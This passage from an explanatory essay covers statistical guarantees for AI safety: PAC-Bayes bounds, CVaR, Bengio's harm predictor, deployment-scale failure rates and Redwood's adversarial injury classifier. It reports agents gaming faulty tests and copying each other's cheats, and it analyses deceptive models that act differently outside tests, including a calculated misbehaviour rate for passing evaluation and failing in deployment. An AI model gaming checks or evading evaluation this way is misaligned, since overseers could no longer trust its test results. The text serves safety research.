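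PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the price by favoring some models before seeing the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that these bounds depend on which models are likely, so the total number of possible models matters much less. A common choice is to favor models with short descriptions. If *C*(*h*) is the number of bits needed to describe *h* in a code fixed in advance, a simple version of the bound is

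$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A developer who starts from an existing model only has to describe the changes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this to models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They restricted training so severely that the changes to a judge with eight billion weights fit into 80 bits, or about 91 including the bits that mark the description's length. At 95 percent confidence, the simple formula adds about 0.20 with 792 examples and 0.01 with 300,000. An ordinary method of adapting the same kind of model needed at least 800,000 bits, which adds 0.96 even with 300,000 examples.

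With a tighter formula and the larger dataset, Lamb and colleagues certified that their judges err on at most 16.9 to 22.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. The restricted judges' error rates on the test cases were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges trained the ordinary way. Such guarantees for large models were out of reach a few years ago, but these are far too loose for catastrophic failures. They also don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms.

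Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained similar bounds for models trained by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. To obtain these bounds, they had to compress what the models had learned by a factor of about 15,000, which reduced performance by 3 to 16 percent. The guarantee applies only to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for LLaMA 2 likewise covered a version with its weights rounded to two bits, and not necessarily the original.

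Testing a finished model on fresh data gives a bound that needs no penalty for how the model was chosen. Lamb and colleagues prefer PAC-Bayes where labeled safety data are too scarce to set any aside. With either method, the bound for a judge holds only while the monitored model, its settings and instructions, and the mix of user prompts stay the same.

### From the average toward the maximum

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that is common in finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction *β* of cases. For a random loss *L*, it equals

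$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\inf_{t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best *t* lies at the boundary of the worst fraction, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in that fraction exceed *t*. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an equivalent description in which an opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to maximize the expected loss, but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/*β*. This is the same limit as in the quantilizer's bound.

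Distributionally robust optimization gives the opponent a different limit. The developer chooses a reference distribution *D*, usually based on past data, and a radius *r*. The standard then limits the worst expected loss over every distribution *Q* within that distance:

$$\sup_{Q:\ d(Q,D)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(x,M(x))\,]$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss and *d* measures the distance between distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places this approach between methods that assume a single distribution is correct and methods that optimize for the worst value in a set. The paper considers the worst-case methods potentially too conservative for practical use.

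Suppose ten equally likely projects have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 10. For the robust standard, let the distance be the total amount of probability the opponent shifts from some projects to others.

| Standard | Parameter | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | *β* = 1 | 2 (the average) |
| CVaR | *β* = 0.5 | 3.8 |
| CVaR | *β* = 0.2 | 7 |
| CVaR | *β* = 0.1 | 10 (the maximum) |
| Distributionally robust | *r* = 0 | 2 (the average) |
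| Distributionally robust | *r* = 0.1 | 3 |
| Distributionally robust | *r* = 0.4 | 6 |
| Distributionally robust | *r* = 0.9 | 10 (the maximum) |

At *β* = 0.2, for example, CVaR averages the two worst losses, 4 and 10. At *r* = 0.4, the opponent moves all the probability from the four harmless projects to the worst one, which raises the average loss by 4.

Neither measure gives a rare disaster its full weight unless the parameter is extreme. If the assistant fails on one project in a million and a failure counts as a loss of 1, CVaR over the worst 1 percent is 0.0001. The disaster counts fully only when *β* is one in a million or less, and estimating CVaR at that level requires a sample that contains disasters.

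With 1,000 samples, CVaR over the worst 1 percent rests on only ten observations. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that the possible error grows in proportion to 1/*β*. Halving this error normally takes four times as much data, but it can take 32 times as much if the losses are heavy-tailed enough. They also show that even when one model is clearly better than another, there is a small but unavoidable probability that a single observation can reverse the choice between them. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR, but the losses must still be exchangeable and never increase as caution increases.

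The main difficulty with the robust standard is choosing the family of distributions. The opponent in the table could only change how often the ten known projects occur. Some measures of distance, such as the KL divergence, always have this limitation when the reference consists of past data, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of project. Other measures allow new cases that resemble old ones. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real deployment distribution is outside the family, but a radius large enough to include every possibility makes the standard a worst-case one again.

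### A cautious predictor of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action just before an AI agent takes it. They argue that the risk of one action may be easier to assess than a system's behavior in every context. Their predictor assigns a prior probability to each of many theories of how the world works, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that theories gain probability when they predict the data well.

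The theories can be compared to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could give that member too little weight. Taking the highest estimate would always be safe, but then one implausible member could veto any action. The proposal is to take the highest estimate among members who are still plausible.

To decide who is plausible, the predictor ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *γ* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $\mathcal{T}_\gamma$ be the theories it keeps and *τ*\* the true one. If *γ* is smaller than *δ* times the prior probability of *τ*\*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds for every action *x* at every time:

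$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_\gamma} P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the chance that an action does harm is 0.1 percent under the first, 2 percent under the second and 60 percent under the third. The weighted average is 0.87 percent. With *γ* = 0.05, the predictor drops the third theory and reports 2 percent. With *γ* = 0.005, it keeps all three and reports 60 percent.

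The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list and had a prior probability above zero. Nobody knows that probability, so nobody can check that *γ* is small enough. If it was one in a million and *δ* is 1 percent, *γ* has to be below one in 100 million, which lets some very implausible theories block an action. If the true theory isn't on the list, the predictor may settle on the one that comes closest to it overall, which could predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about the rare event that does harm. A second bound, for independent data, is tighter but holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

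The 2024 paper tests the idea in a small game. An agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns, and the game explodes and kills the agent if a reward is too high. With a very small *γ*, the predictor rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *γ* near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. With values in between, the agent did about as well as it did when the predictor averaged the theories. The bound is not yet a clear practical improvement, even in a game where the true theory was certain to be on the list.

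Another problem is that one theory might predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data will fit the wrong theory better. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and counting tampering as harm, so that the predictor can block the first attempt. They leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that only approximates the predictor.

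The predictor could also be dangerous itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore bound the probability that training produces a predictor that hides serious harm:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favors some predictors over others. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common, the risk is at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small, because hiding a large harm takes coordinated errors across many questions and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. These arguments are reasonable,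 but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The bound also defines harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it does not cover dangers that cannot be inferred from the data. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using such a predictor as one guardrail among several, with independent checks.

### Certificates for regulators

Regulators could use statistical bounds to decide whether a system may go on sale. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and other major frameworks require developers to control risk without giving a number for acceptable risk. It proposes that a public authority set a maximum failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then test the system on inputs sampled from that range and get a certificate if a statistical upper bound on the failure rate is below the maximum.

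Their example is a car's emergency braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, taken from aviation. The authority divides this allowance among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If condition *i* occurs with frequency *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and the system fails in it with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the requirement is

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\le\varepsilon$$

To estimate each *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the test makes many small random changes to an image and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. If these confidence scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the chance that a score crosses the danger line. The test repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

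The example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl did not certify a real braking system. Their margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and shrinking it to one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would require about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> images. For language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee fails, though the estimates can still be good. In one check with typing errors, the method estimated a model's robustness at 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61 percent. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the limit for the brakes.

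The certificate lapses as soon as real conditions move outside the stated range, and any major update to the system requires a new certificate. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and makes the car stop safely. They do not claim protection against deliberate attacks, and they warn that random samples could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The proposal's main strength is that somebody must publicly choose the acceptable failure rate, and others can repeat the test and prove the certificate wrong.

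### Whether a stable distribution is too much to assume

The practical case for high-probability guarantees is strong. Developers learn about a neural network's behavior mostly from samples, and formal verification does not scale to the largest models. A checkable failure bound of one in a billion is worth more than an uncheckable guarantee of zero failures. Society also accepts small risks elsewhere. Aviation regulators allow a critical system a tiny failure rate, and nobody expects a speed limit to prevent every accident.

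The usual reply is that aircraft parts stay the same after certification and AI systems often don't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons: people discover new abilities in a model after its release, an outside supplier may update the model without the knowledge of the company that uses it, and a capable agent changes its own surroundings. Zhu and colleagues exclude such changing environments from their bounds, including the live online tools that many agents use.

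A deceptive model makes this much worse, because it can behave differently wherever tests differ from real use. In the study of evaluation awareness described earlier, the best model gave a test record a higher score than a real one 89 percent of the time. If *A* is this figure and *J* is the largest gap between the shares of real and test records that a detector can label "real", then

$$A\le\tfrac{1}{2}+J-\tfrac{1}{2}J^2$$

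With *A* = 0.89, *J* is at least 0.53. A model that misbehaved whenever it applied that label would fail at least 53 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. A distributionally robust guarantee would need a radius of at least 0.53 to allow for this, and would then permit failure more than half the time. There is no evidence that the model behaves this way, but more samples from the same tests would not rule it out. The study's records also may not resemble how the model is actually tested and used.

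Some high-probability guarantees don't assume a stable distribution. The main bound in Bengio's 2024 paper holds even when the data change over time or depend on the agent's own actions, but it requires a true theory that already accounts for those changes, including whatever a deceptive agent might do. Developers can also keep sampling after release and recalibrate when conditions drift, which works well if early failures do little harm.

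High-probability guarantees are therefore a sensible target for a braking camera, or for a judge that monitors one fixed model. For an agent that could recognize tests and cause irreversible harm, these guarantees are only as reliable as the evidence that the agent behaves the same way outside tests, and test scores can't provide that evidence.

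## How rare failures add up across a large deployment

A bound on the failure rate describes a single use of a system, but people may use a popular AI model more than a billion times a day. If each of *n* uses fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}$$

Garrabrant applied the same formula to random draws. In a deployment, ordinary use supplies the draws, so no search is needed. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. The table assumes one billion uses a day.

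| Failure rate per use | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| One in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| One in 10 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 4% |

Keeping the chance of any failure in a year below 1 percent requires a failure rate below about one in 36 trillion uses. That figure counts every use, including the many that could never lead to the failure. If only one use in 10,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, the model can fail on about one opportunity in 3.6 billion and still meet the target.

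### What a clean test record can establish

A system with failure rate *p* passes *m* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^m=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The Clopper–Pearson interval gave 5.3 instead of 3 because it used 99 percent confidence and split the remaining 1 percent between an upper and a lower limit. After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. Showing a rate below one in 36 trillion would take about 109 trillion clean tests, or roughly 300 years of the model's entire traffic.

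In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger asks how likely a deployment is to include a failure after *m* clean tests. Let *q* be the chance that the model behaves acceptably on each use. Hubinger starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *m* acceptable results, Bayes' rule gives *q* the probability density (*m* + 1)*q*<sup>*m*</sup>. The chance that the next *n* uses are all acceptable is then

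$$\int_0^1 q^n\,(m+1)\,q^m\,dq=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

and the chance of at least one failure is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

With a million tests and a billion uses, this probability is 99.9 percent. With as many tests as uses, it is 50 percent, and reducing it to 1 percent takes about 99 tests for every use.

Hubinger also considers deployments that can survive a few failures. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least *k* failures is roughly (*n*/(*m* + *n*))<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least five failures is about 3 percent when there are as many tests as uses, but 99.5 percent with a million tests and a billion uses. Tolerating a few failures therefore helps only when the number of tests is similar to the number of uses.

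The uniform prior is rather pessimistic, since before testing it gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that the failure rate is below one in a billion. If the prior instead treats every tenfold range of failure rates between one in a trillion and 1 as equally likely, the chance of at least one failure is about 52 percent. The answer depends heavily on what the developer believed before testing, which is a good reason not to read 99.9 percent as a forecast. But under either prior, a million tests cannot show that a billion uses will be safe.

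A deceptive model could exploit the gap even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. Hubinger imagines a model that misbehaves at random, but rarely enough that the first instance is likely to come after release. With a million tests and a billion real uses, the best rate for this strategy is about once in 145 million interactions. The model would then have a 99.3 percent chance of passing every test and, if it passed, a 99.9 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment.

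### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Decades ago, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, a single machine would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 machines running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

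The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time. An AI model with a billion daily uses reaches 100 million uses in under three hours.

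Littlewood and Strigini also derived a version of Hubinger's result for continuous operation. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that software which has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if the test record is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Much more confidence than this requires other evidence, and they doubted that a good development process could supply enough.

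In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the message of their earlier work still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was now doubtful whether the program that checks the results could be trusted. They also gave more weight to evidence that software has no faults at all, which can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Suppose a developer gives a 10 percent chance to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over all possible failure rates. After a million tests without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next billion uses falls to about nine in a million.

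That number is far too optimistic for a language model. It assumes that a faulty system would probably fail often enough to be caught in testing. It also assumes a real chance that the system never fails, which is rarely the case for a model that samples its answers.

Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, that developers of self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do at least as well. When the study appeared, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told Automotive Fleet. He and Kalra expected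 the necessary driving to take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years.

Self-driving cars entered service before the evidence on their safety was complete, which has sped up its collection. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. All those miles were on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, so they are weak evidence about other roads. Evidence about the worst crashes accumulates slowly, as the company's figures for Atlanta show. Waymo (2026) reports driving 5.4 million miles there, enough to show statistically significant reductions in airbag deployments and injuries. A typical human driver would have been in only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 30 percent of the time.

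### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures can hide large differences in risk. Two prompts may both get a safe answer even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a trillion. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent the same safety prompts to several models many times and found that models with similar scores after only a few tries per prompt could have substantially different failure rates.

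Jones and colleagues used this kind of information to forecast failures. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method estimates how high those probabilities will be as the number of queries grows.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The highest value among *n* queries will usually be somewhere near *Q*(*n*). Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. This is one of the few shapes that the largest of many random values tends to follow. In that tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along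 a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line is a power law, with positive constants *C* and *k*:

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least *e*<sup>−20</sup>, or two in a billion, and one in 1,000 has at least *e*<sup>−14</sup>, or eight in ten million. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.7. The forecast is then that one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least *e*<sup>−6.86</sup>, or about one in 1,000. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

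The main experiment concerned requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance, drew small test sets from them and predicted the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For efficiency, they mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all the combinations they tried. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

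Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The estimates in that test were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

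They also tested whether instructions that specialize a model for a job, such as health assistant, would make it choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were again close, with an average error of about 15 percent. But these were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

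Another finding bears directly on the compounding formula. The total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. With *p*<sub>*i*</sub> as the elicitation probability of query *i*, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

so an attacker who keeps asking can eventually succeed without finding an especially effective prompt.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means forecasting for a million times as many. Nobody has checked whether the trend continues that far, though they think it would. The method is therefore most useful for a developer who has representative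 records of past use and is studying a failure whose probability varies gradually across queries. Estimating a single tiny probability when not even near misses can be observed requires other methods.

### Copies of one model fail together

The compounding formula treats uses as independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If 1,000 copies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing tomorrow and fail independently, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one failure and practically no chance that all 1,000 fail. If a single event would make every copy fail, the chance of any failure is only 0.1 percent, but all 1,000 would fail at once. Both cases average one failure a day. When failures are correlated, the formula overestimates the chance of any failure and greatly underestimates the chance that many copies fail together.

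The difference matters most for backups. Having one copy of a model check another copy's work adds nothing if both fail on the same tasks, and the same is true of having copies vote on a decision.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so that even teams that never communicate tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs.

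*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect in language models. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is about as useful as averaging this many independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them are about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents trading in a simulated market were right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, but ten agents were still only about as informative as 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are large or come from the same company.

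These measurements depend on what counts as independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excessive agreement can almost vanish under a different baseline. Less of the agreement looks surprising if the baseline accounts for some questions being hard for everyone. The cause matters little to someone relying on a backup, though, because the backup fails either way.

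Correlated tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and Broadwater warns that estimates can be too optimistic when repeated answers are correlated. For example, a thousand variations on one prompt may reveal little more than the first few.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams read each other's output, so one agent's failure can also cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated.

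In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which labeled each program accepted or rejected. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

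Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after its review also cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that agents take the record as permission to cheat and also learn from it how to cheat. The note's effect supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

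Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

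Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after one warning if the record had no labels, but 82 percent did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

The spread stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, though, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every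 task was a programming problem with a broken test, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks begin in real use.

They do show that a failure rate measured on isolated agents can be badly wrong for a team. A simple model of contagion makes the same point. If each failure causes *r* further failures on average, and *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

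With *r* at 0.5 the total is two, and with *r* at 0.9 it is ten. Once *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak can grow until every agent it can reach is affected or somebody stops it. Halving the rate of first failures halves the expected harm, while lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts it by four fifths. For teams of agents, slowing the spread may therefore reduce harm more than making each agent slightly more reliable.

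### When failures can be fixed

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that rare failures dominate at scale because of repeated exposure, amplification from one system to others, and competitive pressures that may favor harmful behavior over time. But Großmann accepts that many applications do not need perfect behavior. If a system fails a thousand times in a billion daily uses, and each failure costs $100, the average cost is a hundredth of a cent per use. That is a good result where failures are small and reversible, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

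Heavy use also makes faults easier to find. A fault that appears once in 100 million uses has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in a million tests. At a billion uses a day, it appears about ten times daily. If developers notice and repair it within a week, it causes about 70 failures.

Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose 3.7-fold while its total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a language model changes weights that it uses for many tasks, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

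A gradual release lets developers stop at the first failure, which helps a lot if that failure does little harm, but it doesn't make the first failure less likely. In Hubinger's model, a system with a million clean uses has a 99.9 percent chance of failing at least once in the next billion. That chance is the same whether the developer expands use in one step or in many, because the chances of getting through each stage without a failure multiply to the same total. A gradual release is therefore a good safeguard against bad advice or broken code, but a poor one against a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

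Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so that developers can see a failure becoming more likely and act before it happens. This works only if the dangerous queries resemble slightly less dangerous ones that users have already sent. Monitoring would give no warning about a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

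## Training against the worst case

Developers can also look for catastrophic failures before release, and adversarial training makes that search part of the training itself. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(M_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

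Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a training example, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its right answer, *θ* is the model's weights, and the loss *ℓ* measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each example, the adversary looks for the change *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, no larger than *ε*, that makes the loss as high as possible. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples, and the two steps repeat.

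This min-max objective takes the worst case over changes to each example and then adds up the results, so a model can score well and still fail near a few of the examples. The adversary rarely finds the true maximum. It usually follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and can get stuck at a local peak, so a low loss may reflect a weak search rather than a robust model.

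The search becomes much harder if the adversary may write any input. In Christiano's example, each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, so doubling the developer's search catches only one more. Some failures that training missed still appear in deployment. A reader of the essay added that an adversary with enough help might find every failure, but that it would be very hard to know that it had.

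### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the limits of adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set out to build a system that would continue a story without describing or implying an injury. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A smaller network, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence involved an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injury was an arbitrary choice of failure, but one that ordinary people could recognize.

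Redwood first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled passages. Contractors then wrote 1,492 passages meant to fool it, and the language model GPT-3 generated 12,514 paraphrases of these. In the last round, contractors produced another 4,904 passages with an editing tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on data that included the latest attacks.

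Even before adversarial training, the baseline filter cut the share of injurious sentences in ordinary stories from about 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent. Redwood achieved this by setting a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence with an estimated injury risk above roughly 0.2 percent. The threshold also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but story quality hardly fell. Human raters preferred the filtered version 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality.

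Adversarial training did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary stories. In the final version of the experiment, Ziegler and colleagues tested each classifier on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline classifier and the one trained on all three kinds of attack each missed two. Two misses are too few for a comparison, since the true rate could have halved or doubled without noticeably changing the count. Even a failure rate of 0.003 percent would mean 30,000 failures a day for a system used a billion times a day.

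The final classifier was harder to attack than the baseline. With the editing tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline and 26 minutes to fool the final classifier. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Both classifiers still failed the worst-case standard, because one person could typically break either in under an hour.

In September 2022 the project's first author, Daniel Ziegler, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. Failures still turned up in random samples, and the classifier missed some blatant injuries. A colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1 percent.

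Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly just learned to recognize the attacks. Many contractors reused a few simple tricks, and Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so the classifier could learn to recognize those tricks without getting better at spotting injuries in general. The contractors had also tried to get the lowest possible score, which pushed them toward borderline cases, such as a remark that only hints at a murder the day before. Few training examples were as blatant as the exploding eyes. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it saw. At an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it judged more than 99 percent of the held-out passages from the tool harmless, although most were injurious.

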